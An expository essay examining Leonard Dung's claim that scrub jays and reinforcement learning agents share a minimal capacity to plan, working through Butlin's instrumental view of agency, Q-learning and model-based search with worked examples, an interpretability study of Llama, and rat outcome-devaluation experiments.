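# Planning and learned sensitivity to instrumental value in animals and reinforcement learning agents

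## The claim that jays and learning machines share a capacity to plan

Planning is choosing actions by their expected consequences. Psychologists look for it in animals, computer scientists build it into machines, and philosophers have proposed it as a mark of agency, the capacity to act rather than merely react. Learning that an action is worth taking for what it makes possible later seems a simpler capacity. A bird may learn to lift a lid, for example, because this lets it reach the seed underneath. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung (2025) treats the two capacities together under planning, one of five dimensions along which he thinks animals and AI systems can have more or less agency. In a summary table, he describes this dimension as "long-term planning; learned sensitivity to instrumental value". His minimal examples are reinforcement learning agents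 and intelligent animals such as scrub jays.

Scrub jays are North American birds of the crow family. They hide acorns and other food in many small stores and return for it later, which biologists call caching. Experiments on what they hide, and where, gave them their reputation as planners. A reinforcement learning (RL) agent is a system that learns from rewards which actions bring the most reward over a sequence of steps. A well-known example, DQN (Deep Q-Network), reached human-level performance on Atari video games in 2015. The philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022) describes it in simplified form in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*. DQN receives the same screen pixels that a human player would see and outputs moves that a human player could make, such as pressing a joystick button. Its reward is the game score. Its makers trained it separately on each game, and it lost the ability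 to play one game when they trained it on another.

### How Dung reaches the claim

Dung takes his definition of planning from work on the harms of AI. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) list four characteristics that tend to increase the agency of an algorithmic system: underspecification (reaching a goal without instructions on how), directness of impact, goal-directedness and long-term planning. They measure long-term planning by the degree to which a system is "designed/trained" to make decisions that depend on one another over time in pursuit of a goal, "and/or make predictions over a long time horizon". *The AI Agent Index* (2025) names the same four characteristics as sources of the new risks from agentic systems.

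Chan and colleagues restrict this definition to algorithmic systems and say they are not defining agency for humans or for arbitrary entities. Dung replaces their "designed/trained" with "able". Because jays are not designed, an account that covers both birds and programs needs some change like this. The change also affects what counts as evidence. A machine's development records show what its makers trained it to do, but evidence of an ability has to come from the system's performance or mechanism.

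Dung argues that planning requires a sensitivity to instrumental value, the value an action or state has because it makes something else of value obtainable later. Without that sensitivity, a system would have no reason to start a plan with several stages, because it would see no value in the early ones. Dung adds, following Butlin's account of agency, that the sensitivity must be learned. Hard-wired behaviour lacks the flexibility that makes planning contribute to agency, so a jay's urge to bury food does not count to the extent that the bird inherits it. Dung concludes that any system with a learned sensitivity to instrumental value has a minimal capacity to plan. RL agents qualify because their training favours the greatest cumulative reward over the greatest immediate reward. Above this minimum, a system's capacity is greater the further ahead it can plan, and Dung expects coherent planning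 over long time scales to correlate strongly with general intelligence in both animals and machines.

The other four dimensions are goal-directedness (preferring some states of the world and acting to bring them about), autonomy (starting one's own behaviour and learning from the world), efficacy (affecting the world without help), and intentionality (acting for reasons).

Dung first treats learned sensitivity as necessary for planning, then as sufficient for minimal planning, but the second claim does not follow from the first. A composer has to be able to tell notes apart, but a listener who can do this is not composing, even minimally. Dung could reply that planning comes in degrees and that the scale can reasonably start where the first ingredient appears. This works if the same kind of thing increases along the scale. If a jay that stores food for the next morning does something different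 in kind from what DQN does, "planning" covers two capacities, and grouping the bird with the program shows rather little. Experiments with food-storing and tool-saving animals, simulations of simple learners in the same tasks, and recordings from brains and trained networks all bear on whether Dung's step holds.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The possible difference in kind is easier to state in the terms that RL researchers use. Julia Haas (2022) illustrates some of them with a cup of coffee in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, and the example can be extended to the rest. The agent is the person who wants coffee, and the environment is everything the agent interacts with but does not control. A state is the situation in which the agent has to choose, such as a kitchen with whole beans and a full kettle. An action is anything the agent can decide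 to do there, such as grinding the beans. Reward is the signal that a learner is built or evolved to obtain more of, and in this example it comes only when the agent drinks the coffee. A policy is the rule, stored or computed, that links states to actions, such as grinding the beans if they are whole and pouring the water if they are already ground.

Grinding brings no reward and is still worth doing. RL researchers express this through expected value, the total reward that an agent can expect from a given state or action onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

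value = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁ is the reward at the next step, r₂ is the reward at the step after that, E is an average over what might happen, and γ is a discount factor, usually between 0 and 1. Suppose that grinding the beans brings a reward of 0, pouring the water brings 0 and drinking brings 10, with γ at 0.9. The value of grinding is then 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, all of it instrumental. A biscuit from the tin brings 3 at once and nothing afterwards. An agent that chose by immediate reward would take the biscuit, while one that chose by expected value would grind the beans. Expected value also depends on the policy, as Haas stresses, so grinding is worth nothing for someone who always wanders off afterwards.

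An agent can come to act on that 8.1 in more than one way. In model-free learning, it learns the values of actions, or a policy, directly from experience. After many mornings on which grinding led to coffee, the agent grinds because the stored value of grinding is high. It need not represent the fact that grinding produces ground coffee. In model-based control, the agent uses a representation of what each action leads to and how good the results are. Grinding yields ground beans, ground beans and hot water yield coffee, and coffee is worth 10, so the agent grinds. Haas describes this as searching a tree of possibilities, as a chess player does when comparing branching lines of play three moves deep.

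On an ordinary morning, a model-based agent and a model-free agent both make coffee, and an observer could not tell them apart. If the kettle breaks, a model-based agent that notices can immediately work out that grinding the beans is pointless. A model-free agent with no experience of broken kettles keeps grinding until enough mornings without coffee have lowered the stored value of grinding.

These terms fit DQN exactly because its makers designed it using them. Applying them to a jay requires assumptions. Haas openly assumes that the minds of living organisms carry out reinforcement learning to some degree, and notes that machine learning researchers can remain agnostic about this. The source of reward also differs. DQN's makers set its reward as the game score, whereas a jay's brain has to turn a taste or a full stomach into something that works as reward, and Haas reports that theorists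 still disagree about how brains do this. An experimenter can therefore look up DQN's reward but has to infer a jay's, which adds uncertainty to any claim that a jay acted for the sake of a later reward.

Instrumental value is also easy to confuse with instrumental conditioning, which is learning in which the consequences of an animal's behaviour strengthen or weaken that behaviour. A rat that presses a lever, gets a pellet and then presses more often has undergone instrumental conditioning. Suppose a box has two levers, each of which sometimes releases a pellet at once, and nothing else in the box ever changes. The rat only has to learn which lever releases pellets more often, and no press puts it in a better position for the next. If one lever instead opens a door to a second chamber with food in it, pressing that lever brings no food but creates a situation in which the rat can get food.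 This is the kind of instrumental value Dung's argument depends on. The rat may well learn to press the door lever through instrumental conditioning too, but an experiment that demonstrates conditioning with the two pellet levers does not demonstrate sensitivity to how actions change later situations.

### What the word "planning" covers

DQN is a model-free learner. It has no representation of what its moves lead to, but by Dung's criterion it still plans minimally. Many RL researchers would not call this planning. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, define planning as "any computational process that uses a model to create or improve a policy" (given in course slides from McGill University, 2026). A system without a model does not plan in this sense. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2025) likewise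 describes model-free agents as "lacking explicit planning mechanisms", and compares their behaviour to fast, intuitive thinking in humans.

Dung takes the idea of learned sensitivity from Butlin, who offers it as a test of agency, not of planning. Butlin uses "planning" more narrowly, to mean finding the best policy with a model that a programmer has supplied, and he denies that this suffices for agency, because it involves no learning. In Butlin's terms, each part of Dung's description can occur without the other. A program with a supplied model plans without having learned anything, and DQN has learned sensitivity to instrumental value without planning. This makes it harder to regard one as simply a low degree of the other.

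Part of the disagreement is verbal, and Dung is entitled to use "planning" broadly. He also recognizes the difference between stored values and represented outcomes, but treats it under goal-directedness instead of planning. He calls choosing actions by calculating the value of their outcomes "goal-directed control", and places it at the upper end of his goal-directedness dimension. Dung expects minimal planning in all mammals and a wide range of other animals, but says it is unclear how widespread goal-directed control is among animals. On his account, then, an animal could count as a planner without representing any of the outcomes that its supposed plans are for.

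The scrub jay is also an odd choice of minimal example. If minimal planning is as common as Dung expects, a mouse would have done. He also holds that even minimal planning depends on a non-trivial degree of intelligence, which suits the jay better but is in tension with his expectation that every mammal can plan in this sense. He mentions scrub jays only in the summary table and cites no experiment on them. The table is probably best read as using the jay to illustrate long-term planning and the RL agent to illustrate learned sensitivity to instrumental value. If so, it gives examples of two different capacities and does not show that jays and RL agents share one.

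The evidence for the two examples also differs. Dung describes three ways to find out how a system scores on planning. The first is to examine its algorithm. For example, AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, runs simulations to select its moves, which shows that it has some ability to plan. The second is to look at its training, since RL typically ensures a sensitivity to instrumental relations. The third is to observe whether the system reliably reaches its long-term goals at the expense of less important short-term ones. A description of an RL agent's training can therefore justify its minimal score before anyone has seen it act with foresight. Nobody can inspect a jay's algorithm, so the case for jays has to rest mainly on their behavior in experiments.

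Because usage differs, "planning" alone will mean evaluating possible future actions by their represented consequences, and "minimal planning" will mean Dung's wider notion.

### Planning, intelligence and moral status

Discussions of jays and machines often conflate three questions: whether a system plans, whether planning is a sign of intelligence, and whether planning is relevant to moral status, which a being has if it matters morally for its own sake. A car's navigation program plans, because it compares possible routes by their represented travel times, but few people would infer that it is generally intelligent or has moral status. A newborn baby has moral status even though it does not plan.

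Dung conjectures that planning correlates with intelligence but offers no measurements. *Agency in humans and AI* (2026) makes the stronger claim that agency is a core element of how AI systems can become more intelligent, and it connects problem-solving with the capacity to identify and initiate plans and sub-goals. On this view, planning would contribute to intelligence. A correlation alone could arise because some other factor, such as a larger memory, produces both.

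Dung is more cautious about moral status. He suggests that long-term goals would give a system interests in its own future, which may bear on a right not to be killed, but he denies that concerning the distant future is what makes interests matter morally. He does not commit to the view that agency of any kind suffices for moral status, and he describes the dominant view as being that moral status depends on sentience, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* that current AI systems lack genuine agency because they operate within rigid, pre-programmed objectives. If they are right, an argument from agency to moral status cannot apply to today's machines, however far ahead they compute.

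## How an agent learns to value actions for what they make possible

Butlin arrived at learned sensitivity to instrumental value by correcting an older theory of agency. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that an action is behaviour controlled by thought, and that thought gains this control through learning. Butlin illustrates the theory with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state whenever a red pellet is in view. Pecking in that state gets the bird something tasty, so it learns to do so. On Dretske's theory, the pecking is an action because the bird learned to peck when in this internal state, and learned this partly because the state occurs when red pellets are present. A thermostat also has an internal state that occurs when the room is cold and turns on the heating, but it does not act, because its manufacturer made that connection and the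 thermostat did not learn it.

Butlin argues that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, it classified one picture at a time, and an algorithm adjusted its connections to bring each answer closer to the correct label. This is supervised learning, in which the feedback specifies the right output for each input. AlexNet developed a pattern of activity that correlates with pictures of pandas and produces the answer "panda". It learned to give that answer because the pattern correlates with pandas, so it meets the conditions. In Butlin's view, however, AlexNet pursues no goal and performs a function without being an agent, as a heart does.

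### The two conditions of the instrumental view

AlexNet's answers do nothing to bring about a better situation later, and Butlin builds his definition on this difference. According to what he calls the instrumental view, an entity is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. It "produces some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs", and does so as the result of a process that includes learning.
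2. This process is "sensitive to instrumental value". That means that information about "input-output-input contingencies" influences the process, and that the process "functions to promote a specific form of feedback over episodes of interaction" with the environment.

The learning condition is close to Dretske's theory. "Selectively" means the output depends on the situation, as the bird's pecking depends on whether a red pellet is in view.

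The sensitivity condition is Butlin's addition. An input-output-input contingency is the fact that a particular output in a particular situation leads to a particular new situation, as when pushing a closed gate leads to an open gate. An episode is a stretch of interaction, such as one game or one search for food, and in RL the specific form of feedback is reward. The learning process therefore has to respond to where outputs lead and work towards more reward over the whole episode. Butlin warns against checking the two conditions separately, because the learning itself has to be sensitive to instrumental value.

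### How value passes back from the food to the gate

DQN, the Atari-playing program, meets the sensitivity condition through a method called Q-learning. For each action a in each state s, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the total discounted reward that will follow. It starts with poor estimates and corrects them after every action, using a quantity called the temporal-difference error:

R + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

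R is the reward that the action has just brought. The state in which the agent now finds itself is s′, and a′ is the action with the highest estimated value there, so Q(s′,a′) is the agent's estimate of the best it can do from its new position. The discount factor γ shrinks this estimate because the reward lies further off. R + γQ(s′,a′) is therefore a fresh estimate of what the action was worth, which the agent makes one step later and with slightly more information. Subtracting the old estimate, Q(s,a), shows how far off it was. The agent then moves the old estimate part of the way towards the fresh one:

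new Q(s,a) = old Q(s,a) + α × (temporal-difference error)

The learning rate α sets how far each update moves Q(s,a) toward its target. If the action ends the episode, no further reward can follow, so Q(s′,a′) counts as 0.

Suppose an agent can either take a crumb, which brings a reward of 1 and ends the episode, or open a gate. Opening the gate brings a reward of 0 but leads to food, and eating the food brings a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9, and let all values start at 0.

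On its first trip, the agent gets no reward for opening the gate and reaches food that it does not yet value. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so the gate's value stays at 0. When the agent then eats, the error is 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, and the value of eating rises by half of that, to 5.

On the second trip, opening the gate leads to a state where the best action, eating, has a value of 5. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the value of opening the gate rises to 2.25. The value of eating then rises to 7.5. On the third trip, the error at the gate is 0.9 × 7.5 − 2.25 = 4.5, and the value of opening it rises to 4.5.

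| | Value of opening the gate | Value of eating the food |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 |
| After trip 1 | 0 | 5 |
| After trip 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| After trip 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |

The crumb's value never rises above 1. By the second trip the gate's value is higher than the crumb's, although opening the gate itself brings no reward. With further trips the gate's value approaches 9, the discounted value of the food. If γ were 0, the gate's value would stay at 0 and the agent would choose the crumb.

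The agent has to make those early trips. After one trip through the gate and one crumb, the gate's value is 0 and the crumb's is 0.5, so an agent that always chose the action with the higher value would never open the gate again. Programmers usually prevent this by making the agent choose at random some of the time.

Credit for the food moves back one action per trip. If a second gate stood in front of the first, the second gate's value would not change until the third trip, when it would rise to 0.5 × 0.9 × 2.25, or about 1.01. Animals show something similar in conditioned reinforcement, in which something regularly followed by reward becomes rewarding itself.

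After three trips the agent has learned two numbers, or three if it has also tried the crumb. None of them represents the fact that the gate leads to food, but that fact still affected the learning, because each correction used the Q(s′,a′) of the state behind the gate. An input-output-input contingency can therefore influence a learner that never represents it.

### How far ahead reward counts

A reward that arrives k steps after the next one counts for γᵏ of its full size. If the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, the total value is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1−γ). With γ at 0.9 the total is 10, as if the agent counted the next 10 rewards in full and ignored the rest. With γ at 0.99 it is 100. Researchers therefore often speak of a horizon of roughly 1/(1−γ) steps, though the decline is gradual and a reward at the horizon still counts for a little over a third of its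 full size.

In the gate example, suppose the food lies behind a row of gates. With γ at 0.9, a fully trained agent prefers the first gate to the crumb if there are at most 21 gates, because 10 × 0.9²¹ is about 1.09 and one more gate brings the value below 1. With γ at 0.99, it prefers the first gate for up to 229 gates.

When choosing, both agents compare two stored numbers, and neither looks ahead. The agent with the longer horizon needs more experience, but its decisions are no more complicated. It needs more experience because credit moves back one gate per trip, so it takes 230 trips for credit to begin to reach the first of 229 gates.

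This is a problem for Dung's scale, on which a system plans better the further ahead it can plan. By changing γ from 0.9 to 0.99, a programmer can increase how long a trained agent will wait for a larger reward instead of taking a smaller one sooner. If waiting longer counts as a greater capacity to plan, that capacity can grow about tenfold without any change in how the agent makes decisions. Similarly, an animal that gives up food now for better food later is sensitive to delayed reward, but we can't tell from the length of the delay whether it considered the future.

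### Cases that test the definition

The instrumental view excludes several systems that learn well or behave cleverly. It excludes AlexNet because the label AlexNet gives one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next. Butlin adds that AlexNet would be excluded even if its labels did have this effect, because its training method compares each label only with the correct label for the current picture.

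A bandit learner also does not learn to value actions for what they make possible. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. The rat with two pellet levers is an example, because it can find the better lever without ever using one press to set up another.

A robot programmed with the route through one particular maze uses each turn to get into position for the next, but it has learned nothing. Nor has a planner in Butlin's narrow sense, which works from a supplied model and, he says, has little autonomy. By this standard, a chess program that searches millions of positions using only hand-written rules and scores is not an agent, while the gate learner with its three numbers is. Butlin can accept this because he is defining agency. This result is more awkward for Dung, whose dimension is planning. He could reply that the chess program works out for itself which moves are useful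 in a given position, but it does so by reasoning from a fixed model, not by learning.

Butlin counts Monte Carlo control, another model-free method, as sensitive to instrumental value because where an action leads affects how much reward follows. The agent plays through many complete episodes and averages the reward that followed each action. It then favours the actions with higher averages and repeats the process. In the gate example, a single trip would give opening the gate a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9 straight away. Unlike Q-learning, the method does not use the state behind the gate when it corrects the gate's value.

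This shows how little his sensitivity condition requires. At the start, the Monte Carlo agent has one option that has averaged 1 and another that has averaged 9. A bandit learner could store the same two averages, but its rewards arrive at once, whereas the Monte Carlo agent got its 9 by reaching a new situation and acting again there. The same averaging procedure can therefore produce an agent in one environment and not in another.

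A learner can also meet the sensitivity condition by learning a model and using it to work out the consequences of possible action sequences before acting, which is called forward search. Butlin's example is R-Max, an algorithm that records which states and rewards follow from its actions and calculates a fixed number of steps ahead. An R-Max agent works forwards through a sequence of actions when it chooses, whereas Q-learning passes information about reward backwards through the sequence during learning. Butlin counts both as instrumental behaviour.

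Engineers often stop an agent's learning once it performs well enough. If the gate agent's learning were stopped, it would keep opening the gate even if the food were permanently removed. Butlin still counts it as an agent, because a learning process of the right kind explains what it does. In his view, it is not yet an agent before training, when it chooses at random, and it gradually becomes one as learning explains more of its behaviour. Defining agents by their capacity to learn would instead count the system as an agent before training but not after its learning stops. Butlin rejects this definition because he thinks a theory of agents should start from what makes an output an action.

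Dung seems to lean the other way. He explains the flexibility that planning needs as being "able to learn instrumental relations", which a frozen agent can no longer do. If he means this strictly, a frozen DQN falls below the minimum on his planning dimension, even though RL agents are his example of a minimal planner. Jays do not raise this problem because they keep learning.

The hardest case is a copy made by supervised learning. Suppose someone records what the trained gate agent does in each state and trains a network like AlexNet to give the same outputs. The copy opens the gate as reliably as the original. Butlin denies that it is an agent, because its training rewarded agreement with the recordings regardless of where the gate led. The gate's instrumental value explains the copy's behaviour only indirectly, through its effect on the recordings. If the original has stopped learning,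 no test of behaviour can distinguish the two. Showing learned sensitivity to instrumental value in Butlin's sense, in a machine or a bird, therefore requires evidence about how the behaviour developed as well as about the finished performance.

### Language models trained only to predict text

In 2022 Butlin applied the definition to large language models such as GPT-3, which learn to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. He concluded that models with only this training are not agents. The training resembles supervised learning, because the actual next word serves as the correct answer and the model's prediction does not affect the text that follows. When people use the model to write, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, so choosing words for what they make possible later would be useful. But Butlin thought the model could not have learned to do this, because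 nothing in its training depended on how its words affected its later input. He treated further training by RL separately.

Later evidence complicates this argument. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) gave the language model Llama 3 70B a task much like the gate example. They describe the model as trained only to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. In each round, the model chose left or right, which took it to one of two states and always earned 0. It then chose left or right again and received a reward. The researchers instructed it to maximize reward and included the record of earlier rounds in its prompt. They ran 100 experiments of 30 rounds each, with random choices in the first seven rounds. The model's parameters did not change, so any learning had to come from the text in its prompt.

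Llama did better than chance and often found the best sequence, but a smaller version, with 8 billion parameters instead of 70 billion, did not. The researchers also fitted simple learning models to Llama's choices. Q-learning fitted better than a version with γ set to 0, which counts only immediate reward (2,729 against 2,864 on a measure of error).

Demircan and colleagues then looked for the temporal-difference error inside Llama. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates the model's internal activity into features. One feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the error that a Q-learning agent would compute. When they switched it off, Llama performed significantly worse and its choices looked less like a Q-learner's. Switching off the feature least correlated with the error did not make Llama's choices less like a Q-learner's. The correlation is far from perfect, but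 the intervention is good evidence that Llama was using something like this error rather than only representing it.

Within the prompt, Llama's outputs affected its later inputs, and a learning process responded to those effects. This weakens Butlin's claim that a text predictor could not have learned to choose outputs for the sake of later ones, but it does not overturn his conclusion, because the process must also function to promote reward. Training kept this mechanism because it helped to predict text, and Butlin had argued that a model that looked ahead only to better predict the next word would not be an agent. Whether Llama counts as an agent during the task therefore depends on what gives a learning process its function.

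### The objection from history

Butlin takes his account of functions from the philosophy of biology. According to the selected-effects theory, a part's function is the effect that explains why organisms have it. Animals have hearts because earlier hearts pumped blood, so the function of a heart is to pump blood, and a heart that fails to do so malfunctions. Not everything that persists because of its effects has a function. A leak in a gas hose may persist because the gas poisons anyone who comes to repair it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function. Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in accepting that natural selection and learning from feedback both create functions.

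Butlin then argues that goals need a more specific history. The system has to store information about how its outputs relate to later inputs and rewards, and use this information to change itself in ways that tend to bring more reward. AlexNet's features have functions, but AlexNet has no goals, whereas DQN has a goal. A goal in this sense is a standard by which an agent's actions succeed or fail. Butlin says he is not describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind.

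An account like this makes agency depend on the past, and the standard objection is the swampman. In this thought experiment, chance events in a swamp produce a perfect replica of a living adult human. The replica would walk into the kitchen and grind the coffee beans just as the original would, but it has never learned anything. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* describes how critics use the case against theories that base the content of thoughts on a history of selection or learning. The objection also applies to agency, because it seems odd to say that the original acts and the replica does not.

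Butlin accepts this result and says that the swampman would not "immediately" be an agent. The replica could begin to learn within minutes, and its later behaviour could then count as agency. Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, independently supports requiring a history, arguing that agency presupposes control and that a system acquires control by learning. This is plausible for animals and trained machines, but less convincing for the swampman, which seems to have control of its hands from the first moment.

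The alternative is to define agency by what goes on in a system now. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) takes the essential property to be the ability to make counterfactual models, which represent what would happen if the agent did one thing or another. The swampman would have this ability at once, but the gate learner, with only its stored values, would seem to lack it. Butlin objects that accounts based on present causes have trouble distinguishing AlexNet from DQN, since neither does much reasoning before it produces an output. A defender of these accounts could reply that neither is an agent. The two sides would then disagree about whether DQN's training makes it a different kind of thing from AlexNet or only gives it a different history, which the swampman case does not settle.

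Dung wants an account of agency that is neutral about origins, so that evolution, human design or some other source could produce an agent. If "learned sensitivity" means that a system can learn instrumental relations now, the swampman qualifies immediately and the account stays fairly neutral. But this reading excludes the frozen agent, which has the right history but can no longer learn.

### The objection from breadth

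The gate learner meets both of Butlin's conditions with three numbers and a rule for updating them, so a person could run it with pencil and paper. Many people will take this as a sign that the definition is too broad.

Butlin's answer is that he is describing the minimum. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) assumes a range of forms of agency, and argues that systems which use a model for forward search can do something one may reasonably call acting for reasons. The gate learner is at the bottom of this range. Its small size is also a poor reason to exclude it, because DQN corrects its estimates by the same principle and differs mainly in using a large neural network instead of a table. The network makes DQN much more skilled, and lets it handle screens it has never seen. But skill is distinct from agency, so anyone who accepts DQN and rejects the gate learner has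 to say what else the network adds that matters for agency.

The reply works better for agency than for planning. In his 2022 paper, Butlin lists making plans among the things humans do that are not essential to agency, so he can call the table an agent without calling it a planner. Dung cannot do the same, because he treats learned sensitivity as enough for minimal planning. His account implies that three numbers on a sheet of paper, together with the rule for updating them, are capable of minimal planning.

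## Planning with a model, and tests that change the outcome

The gate learner's three numbers record how good each action has been, but not why. If the agent also stored where each action leads, it could work out the gate's value whenever it had to choose, and would not need to store it. Psychologists found a way to tell these two kinds of agent apart by their behavior, and used it on rats decades before DQN. They change how much the food is worth to the animal while it is away from the task, then check whether the animal still works for the food.

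### How forward search works

R-Max, Butlin's example of an algorithm that searches forwards, needs only two tables. One gives the expected next state for each action in each state, and the other gives the expected reward in each state. For the gate agent, the first table would record that opening the gate leads to the food. The second would list a reward of 10 for the food, 1 for the crumb and 0 for the open gate.

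To choose an action, the agent looks up where each available action leads from its current state, then where the next actions lead from each of those states, and so on for a fixed number of steps. This produces a tree in which each branch is a possible future. The agent adds up the discounted rewards along each branch and takes the first action on the branch with the highest total. Looking two steps ahead, the gate agent compares 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 for the gate with 1 for the crumb, and opens the gate. Looking only one step ahead, it would compare 0 with 1 and take the crumb. After each move, the agent can build a new tree from its new state, so it never has to commit to more than one step.

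Actions often have uncertain results, and the agent then has to average over them. Liljeholm (2021), in *Agency and goal-directed choice*, gives the general formula:

Q(s,a) = Σ T(s,a,s′) × [r(s′) + γ × max Q(s′,a′)]

T(s,a,s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and r(s′) is the reward there. The other symbols mean the same as in Q-learning, and the sum runs over every possible next state. If the gate jams one time in five and leaves the agent with nothing, opening it is worth 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 0 = 7.2. The part in square brackets is almost the same as the fresh estimate in Q-learning, but a Q-learner has to go through the gate to find out s′, whereas a model-based agent gets it from its table.

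R-Max examines every branch, which is feasible only in small environments. The number of possible futures "explodes" as one looks further ahead (Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman, 2017, *The hippocampus as a predictive map*). With 30 possible moves at each turn, there are 30⁵ sequences of five moves, or 24.3 million. Programs for board games therefore search selectively. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017 for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, used a neural network to estimate how good each position was and which moves were worth exploring. Its search added positions to the tree one at a time, used each new estimate to update the estimates of the moves that led there, and concentrated on moves with high estimates.

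AlphaZero had the rules of each game built in, so it did not have to learn what its moves led to. Its successor MuZero, from 2019, also learned a model of its environment. The model predicted only what the search needed, such as the coming reward and the value of the position, and did not reproduce the board or the screen. Like R-Max, MuZero combines learning with forward search, but it works in environments far too large to represent in tables.

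Even selective search takes a lot of time and computation. Kool (2018) describes model-based methods as inevitably needing more time and resources than looking up a stored value. An agent that searches uses these extra resources at every choice, but benefits mainly when something has changed since it last learned.

### Making the food worthless

Suppose the gate agent has made its three trips and stores a value of 4.5 for opening the gate. Someone then gives it the same food somewhere else and makes the food worthless. When the agent returns, a model-free version still has the same stored value and opens the gate. A model-based version has changed one entry in its reward table from 10 to 0, so it computes 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 for the gate and takes the crumb.

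The model-free agent would eventually learn to do the same if it kept finding worthless food behind the gate. On its first trip, though, the stored value of eating there is still 8.75 when the agent opens the gate, so the gate's value rises to 6.19 before the agent eats and finds no reward. The gate's value falls on each later trip and drops below 1 on the sixth. The two agents therefore behave differently for only a short time, so an experimenter has to test them before the model-free agent catches up.

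In an outcome devaluation experiment, researchers train an animal to work for a food, make that food less attractive away from the task, and then let the animal work again without delivering any food. Testing without reward, called an extinction test, prevents the animal from discovering during the test that its action now produces something unpleasant. Any animal will gradually stop working if no food arrives, so the researchers check whether the devalued group works less than a control group for which the food has kept its value.

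Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food whether or not they pressed. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in the other they alternated within each session. The researchers then used lithium chloride injections to make the rats ill after eating, giving the experimental group an aversion to the food it had earned and the control group an aversion to the free food.

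In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less in the extinction test. Both groups had been ill and had learned to dislike something, so neither illness nor a general loss of appetite explains the difference. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The most natural explanation is that the rats' pressing depended on some representation of the particular food it produced. If training had only strengthened a tendency to press, or stored a number for how good pressing was, the two groups should have pressed equally.

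### What a rat has to taste again

A rat may learn to dislike a food but not immediately change what it does to get it. Balleine and Dickinson later trained thirsty rats to press a lever for sugar water in a single session and then made them ill once. In the extinction test, only the rats that had tasted the sugar water again after the illness pressed less. They call this incentive learning, in which an animal learns the new worth of an outcome by experiencing it. In their view, the illness links the taste to sickness, but the rat discovers that it now dislikes the taste only when it drinks again. Adams and Dickinson had paired food with illness several times, so their rats had tasted the food again after being ill.

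Robert Rescorla got a different result. He trained rats to press a lever for one reward and pull a chain for another, and paired one of the rewards with illness. The rats then performed the action that had earned that reward less often, without having to taste it again. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) suspected that the difference depended on how close an action was to the reward. In the earlier experiments, the rats had pressed the lever and then pushed a panel to reach the drink, whereas Rescorla's rats had no panel to push.

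Balleine and colleagues therefore trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order. Half of the rats had to press a lever and then pull a chain, and the other half had to do the reverse. The first action earned nothing by itself but allowed the second to earn a drink, so it had the same kind of instrumental value as opening the gate. The rats learned the sequence with water and then had one 30-minute session with sugar water. They were sensitive to the order. They were most likely to perform the second action within two seconds of the first, but performing the second did not make the first more likely.

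In the first experiment, eight rats became ill straight after the sugar session and eight became ill six hours later, too late to associate the illness with the sugar. In the next day's extinction test, the rats that had become ill straight away performed the second action much less than the others, but the first action just as often. In the second experiment, all 16 rats became ill straight away. The researchers then gave half of them sugar water and the other half plain water, with the lever and chain out of reach. The rats given sugar water later performed the first action less than those given plain water.

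This second result is particularly hard for a model-free account to explain, because tasting the sugar gave the rats no new experience of the first action. A learner with a stored value for that action would have behaved the same in both groups, so the rats' first action must have depended on a representation of the sugar. In terms of the two tables, the rats' model contained the fact that the sequence led to sugar, but the entry for sugar's value changed only when they drank it again.

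The drop in the second action is easier to explain without forward search. Balleine and colleagues suggest that the rats had come to associate the sight of the lever or chain nearest to the reward with sugar, and that this association excited them and made them work faster. Illness would remove the excitement at once, without the rats having to work out where the action led. Balleine and colleagues also consider a simpler explanation, that the rats linked the first action to vaguer features of the sugar than the second. With eight rats in each group, these experiments cannot settle which explanation is right. But they suggest that devaluation gives stronger evidence of forward search when it affects an early step in a sequence, such as the gate, than when it affects the last step before the food.

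### Habits and broken contingencies

The results so far come from moderately trained rats. Pereira, Godinho and colleagues (2026) explain in *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* that extensive training can make an action insensitive to devaluation, so that the animal keeps working for food it will not eat. Psychologists call such an action a habit, and contrast it with goal-directed action, which depends on what the action produces and how much the animal currently wants it. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, a post on an AI safety forum, quotes Sutton and Barto's textbook, which describes habits as controlled by "antecedent stimuli" and goal-directed behaviour as controlled by its consequences.

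An animal could ignore devaluation because it has a high stored value for pressing, as the gate learner does for opening the gate, or because it repeats what it has often done in that place, with no value involved. Pereira and colleagues list both mechanisms. A failed devaluation test does not distinguish them, though researchers often equate habits with model-free learning.

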